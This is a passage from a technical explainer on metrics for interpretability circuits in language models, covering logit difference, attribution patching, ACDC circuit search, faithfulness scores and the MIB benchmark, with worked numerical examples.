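To tell the cases apart, Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each answer's logit or log-probability separately and reporting several metrics. The extra calculations take little compute compared with running the model, and agreement between metrics is stronger evidence than any one of them. Where the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most because it is roughly linear, cancels influences common to both tokens, and shows partial effects that don't change the top answer. These are good reasons to use it to search for components, but it is still necessary to check what makes up a high score. Nanda also co-wrote the comparison with Zhang, so the two sets of recommendations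 are not independent.

### Fractional logit difference decrease

The standard normalisation fails when both prompts have the same right answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched between IOI sentences that differed only in the order of the names in the first clause. "Mary" was correct in both, so the gap in the denominator would have been close to zero. They divided by the original logit difference instead:

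FLDD = 1 − LD_patched / LD_original

The fractional logit difference decrease is 0 if the patch changes nothing, 1 if it makes the names equally likely, and above 1 if it makes the model prefer the wrong name. The patch can make the model prefer the wrong name because it transfers the signal about which position to avoid into a sentence where "Mary" is in that position.

They preferred this measure to accuracy because several components often share a task. Patching one direction in the activations of an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but the model switched to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Measured by accuracy alone, the patch would have seemed to have little effect, although three components with effects of that size could together reverse the answer.

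The same patch also shows how a large effect can mislead. Replacing the layer's entire activation had an effect of −8% on the same scale, meaning that it slightly helped the model. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that could not influence later layers, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They concluded that the patch had activated a normally dormant pathway. The logit difference correctly measured the patch's effect on the output, but that effect was not evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction.

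### Gradient estimates

Patching every component separately takes one run for each. Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with output a, the estimate is

change in LD ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇LD

where ∇LD is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the component's output in the corrupted run. He estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

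The method assumes that the metric changes linearly as the output moves from its corrupted to its clean value. On IOI it worked well for individual heads but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. The estimate should be worse for a metric that curves sharply. In the two-token example, the gradient of the probability at a logit difference of −6 predicts that adding 2 to the logit difference will raise the probability by 0.5 percentage points, but the true rise is about 1.6. If the metric is the logit difference, the predicted rise of 2 is exact.

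In a real network, however, much of the nonlinearity arises before the logits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the error of the estimates across metrics for 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The relative error was 33.3% for a single logit, 38.9% for the logit difference (95% confidence interval 33.1% to 44.7%), and 40.9% for both probability and log-probability (35.0% to 46.8% for each). These intervals overlap heavily, so logit difference had at most a small advantage over probability and log-probability. Zhang and Wang attribute the nearly identical errors of those two metrics to changes small enough for both to behave almost linearly, so the test is weak evidence about larger patches.

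Their main experiments used log-probability. In those on IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11, one of the previous token heads, by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th of 144 by actual patching but 27th by the estimate. Adding a correction based on the second derivative moved it up to 12th. A researcher who chose the top 20 heads from the uncorrected ranking for closer study would have left it out.

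## Scoring and searching for whole circuits

When researchers patch a single component, a negative effect is useful because it shows that the component works against the correct answer. Negative effects cause problems when researchers combine many components into one score for a circuit. In the invented example with four heads, heads A, B and C contributed +2.5, +1.5 and −1.0, and the model's logit difference was 3.0. A circuit that leaves out head C has a logit difference of 4.0, or 133% of the model's. A search for the highest score therefore selects this circuit over the one with all three heads, whose logit difference equals the model's.

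### The ACDC algorithm

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much this matters in practice. Their search algorithm, ACDC, works on edges, the connections between pairs of components. Each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so a researcher can change what one component receives from another without affecting what any other component receives. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when the graph separates each head's query, key and value inputs. ACDC removes edges as follows:

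1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Start with the complete graph at the final output and work back towards the input, taking the edges into each component one at a time.
3. Cut the edge temporarily, so that the receiving component gets the sender's output from the corrupted prompt.
4. If the cut makes the circuit's score worse by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

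By default, ACDC scores a circuit by the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, so a cut worsens the score if it increases the divergence. If ACDC uses the logit difference instead, a cut worsens the score if it lowers the logit difference. A higher threshold lets each cut worsen the score by more, which leaves a smaller circuit. With KL divergence and a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads on IOI, all of them in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

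### Searches that maximise logit difference

When the search used logit difference as its objective, some circuits scored above 15, though none with many edges did. The full model scored 4.11 on Conmy and colleagues' IOI prompts and about 3.55 on the wider set from 2022. A logit difference of 4.11 means odds of about 61 to 1 in favour of the right name, while 15 means more than 3 million to 1. Circuits that score so far above the full model can do the task, but they don't describe how the model does it.

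Conmy and colleagues measured how well each search recovered the known circuit. They varied the threshold and plotted the share of the circuit's edges that the search found against the share of other edges that it wrongly included. The area under this curve (the ROC curve) is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for random guessing. They compared ACDC with two older methods they had adapted. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and HISP ranks components by a gradient estimate of their importance.

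| Search method | Area with KL divergence | Area with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| HISP | 0.789 | 0.836 |

HISP probably avoided the problem because it takes the absolute value of each estimate, so a component that lowers the logit difference ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. It also scores every component in the intact model, whereas ACDC decides on each cut in a circuit whose logit difference may already exceed the model's because of earlier cuts.

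These areas measure agreement with a hand-assembled circuit. Conmy and colleagues warn that this circuit probably contains unnecessary edges and lacks some important ones. The type of ablation mattered about as much as the metric. Replacing outputs with zeros, instead of with outputs from corrupted prompts, lowered ACDC's area to 0.539 with KL divergence and 0.447 with logit difference.

### Why the search loses negative heads

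Logit difference was the best metric for detecting negative name movers in Zhang and Nanda's patching experiments, yet ACDC failed to find them at any threshold when it used the same metric. These results are compatible because patching measures every head's effect and can detect large effects of either sign, while ACDC keeps a component only if cutting it lowers the logit difference by more than the threshold. Cutting a negative head raises the logit difference, so ACDC removes the head however strong its effect.

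Conmy and colleagues tried two other rules. The first removes an edge if doing so does not move the circuit's logit difference much further from the model's. This was unstable. In one run of an early version, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, removing a helpful component brings the two closer, so ACDC discards components it would have kept if the circuit's had been below. The second rule keeps any edge whose removal changes the logit difference substantially in either direction. In principle this should keep the negative heads, but on IOI it recovered the known circuit even less well than ordinary logit difference did.

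### KL divergence as the objective

KL divergence is zero only when the circuit's output matches the model's exactly, so it increases whether the circuit overshoots the model's logit difference or falls short of it. It also doesn't require a contrast token, and Conmy and colleagues considered it the least flawed metric they had tried.

ACDC recovered the negative name movers only with very small thresholds. At a threshold of 0.00398, about a fourteenth of the one that gave the nine-head circuit, it kept 443 edges, including some from both negative heads. It also kept several heads that the 2022 study had not identified.

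The threshold may have had to be so low partly because removing a negative component produces a smaller KL divergence than removing a helpful one of equal strength, which makes negative components easier to lose. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with a logit difference of 3. If cutting a helpful component lowers the circuit's logit difference to 2, the KL divergence is 0.031, but if cutting a negative component raises it to 4, the divergence is only 0.017. The model already gives the correct token a probability of 95%, and raising this to 98% changes the distribution less than lowering it to 88%.

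The main objection to KL divergence, as in patching, is that it also measures changes unrelated to the task. On IOI, an edge that moves probability from "the" to "her" affects the KL divergence but not the logit difference, so a search using KL divergence may keep the edge even though it doesn't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John".

A search guided by KL divergence can also return a circuit that gets the task wrong. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python docstring. With KL divergence and a threshold of 0.095, the resulting circuit had 34 edges and closely resembled the one other researchers had found by hand, but its mean logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model. A search with logit difference produced a circuit with a mean logit difference of 0.32. This circuit also had a lower KL divergence than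 the first (0.67 against 1.2), but it had 98 edges.

KL divergence can also become infinite because of rounding. Softmax should give every token some probability, but computers round very small values to zero. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem with Pythia-160M and reported logit and probability differences instead. Their experiments with KL divergence led to the same qualitative conclusions.

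### Retesting the 87% figure

Evaluating a finished circuit raises the same difficulties. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the 2022 IOI circuit. They measured logit difference recovered, which is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% for this circuit.

The original circuit was described as a set of connections between heads but tested by ablating whole heads. When whole heads are ablated, each head left in the circuit still sends its output to every later component, including ones the circuit doesn't connect it to. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the individual edges outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies. The median prompt then scored well over 100%. They found this concerning because this test best represents the original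 hypothesis.

Scores were lower when the replacement outputs came from single prompts instead of an average, and lower again when the ablation ignored token positions. They rose with the number of prompts in the average and were higher for one order of the two names than for the other.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single correct score underlies these numbers, because "the ablation partly determines the task." On IOI, if the ablation replaces outputs with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. If it replaces them with an average over similar sentences, the average already supplies that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name is right.

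They demonstrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's value with the one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuits for two such models by replacing values with zero, but had searched for them by replacing values with those from other prompts. Once Miller and colleagues made the definition and the search consistent, all three search methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

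### Averages over prompts

Logit difference recovered also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher values when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. Two invented pairs of prompts show what can go wrong:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
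|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| First pair, prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| Second pair, prompt 1 | 3.5 | 7 | 200% |
| Second pair, prompt 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 0% |

For the first pair, the ratio of the means is 4 / 4.1, or 98%, while the mean of the ratios is 538%. The circuit is off by about the same amount on both prompts (1 and 0.9), but the mean of the ratios is so high because the model's own score is close to zero on one of them. For the second pair, both methods give exactly 100% because the errors cancel, although the circuit is off by 3.5 on each prompt. Averaging the absolute gap on each prompt would avoid both problems, giving 0.95 for the first pair and 3.5 for the second.

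Both problems could affect the real IOI circuit. With whole-head ablation, Miller and colleagues found several prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. They recommend examining the worst cases as well as the average.

Wu and colleagues reply that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so a poor score could not come from fitting the circuit to other prompts, yet some scores were still terrible. Those scores usually came from prompts on which the full model showed almost no preference, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The pattern held for IOI, where they used logit difference, and for their other two language tasks, where they used probability difference. The model's weak preference convincingly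 explains the scores in the tens of thousands of percent, but it does not rule out errors that cancel on prompts where the model has a clear preference.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A more direct test is to search for prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits, looking for the inputs with the largest KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. The circuits for IOI and the Python task failed to behave like the model even on ordinary inputs from the original tasks.

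*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a circuit picks the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong. With everything outside the circuit replaced by average outputs, the 2022 IOI circuit scored 0.956 on a normalised mean logit difference, where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the full model. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

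A mean logit difference could hardly have revealed this, because GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 225 of 26,000 prompts in one test set. Searching with KL divergence did not fix it either. The ACDC circuit reproduced 11.8% of the errors, and Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, reproduced 11.4%. Edge Pruning's circuits also overshot the model's logit difference when the ablation used average outputs, scoring 1.486, compared with 1.002 when it used outputs from other prompts. So a KL objective does not prevent overshooting under every ablation.

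The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits preserve fewer wrong answers than right ones. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 2B gave wrong answers to 38% of the prompts used to find a circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. For IOI, Zhang and colleagues restored selected attention heads at 63 combinations of head and token position. On new prompts, this raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had evidently left out computations that lead the model to particular wrong answers.

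### The MIB benchmark

Logit difference remains the standard score for comparing search methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks, define the faithfulness of a circuit as

f = (LD_circuit − LD_empty) / (LD_model − LD_empty)

where LD_empty is the logit difference with every component ablated. The contrast token is the right answer to the corrupted prompt. They acknowledge that no metric is perfect and cite Zhang and Nanda's experiments as their reason for choosing this one.

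Researchers have used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs the task and for how closely it matches the model, and each meaning has its own score. Both scores cover ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. If leaving out negative components raises f to 1.4, the extra 0.4 improves the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used both scores, suggests CPR for finding what makes a model perform well and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm.

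CMD doesn't fully solve the problem of negative components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will include them in the circuit, which lowers f and can worsen the CMD. This is most likely in small circuits, which may include a strong negative head but not the many weaker helpful components that outweigh it in the full model.

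EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs, performed best on average. On IOI in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.02, compared with 0.72 for random circuits. Patching every edge exactly did much worse than EAP-IG, at 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had to use fewer prompts for the exact method, and because the effects of removing edges one at a time do not reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

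### Different circuits with similar behaviour

A second search may find a different circuit even when the first circuit scores well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of the same data for each of three tasks and three models. They scored edges by logit difference for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and by probability difference for year completion. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either, and the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. Part of the instability comes from variation across prompts. Even when measured exactly, the effects of single edges in GPT-2 small typically had a standard deviation of about half their mean. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap between resampled circuits with every circuit, and tentatively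 suggest 80% as the minimum for calling one stable.

Wording also contributes to the variation. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. They doubt that a whole task has a single circuit.

Circuits with different edges may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC with KL divergence to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, and each group of circuits came from tokens of a different frequency. Circuits from rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared edges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

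EAP-IG, the best method in MIB, did much worse than ACDC on this copying task. In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits retained 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size retained 2% to 15%. MIB's comparison did not include ACDC and used different tasks, models and scores, so this result does not show that ACDC is better in general. Bayat Makou and colleagues also confirmed that a circuit's apparent accuracy depends on whether the test keeps only the chosen edges. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components raised it by up to 85 percentage points.
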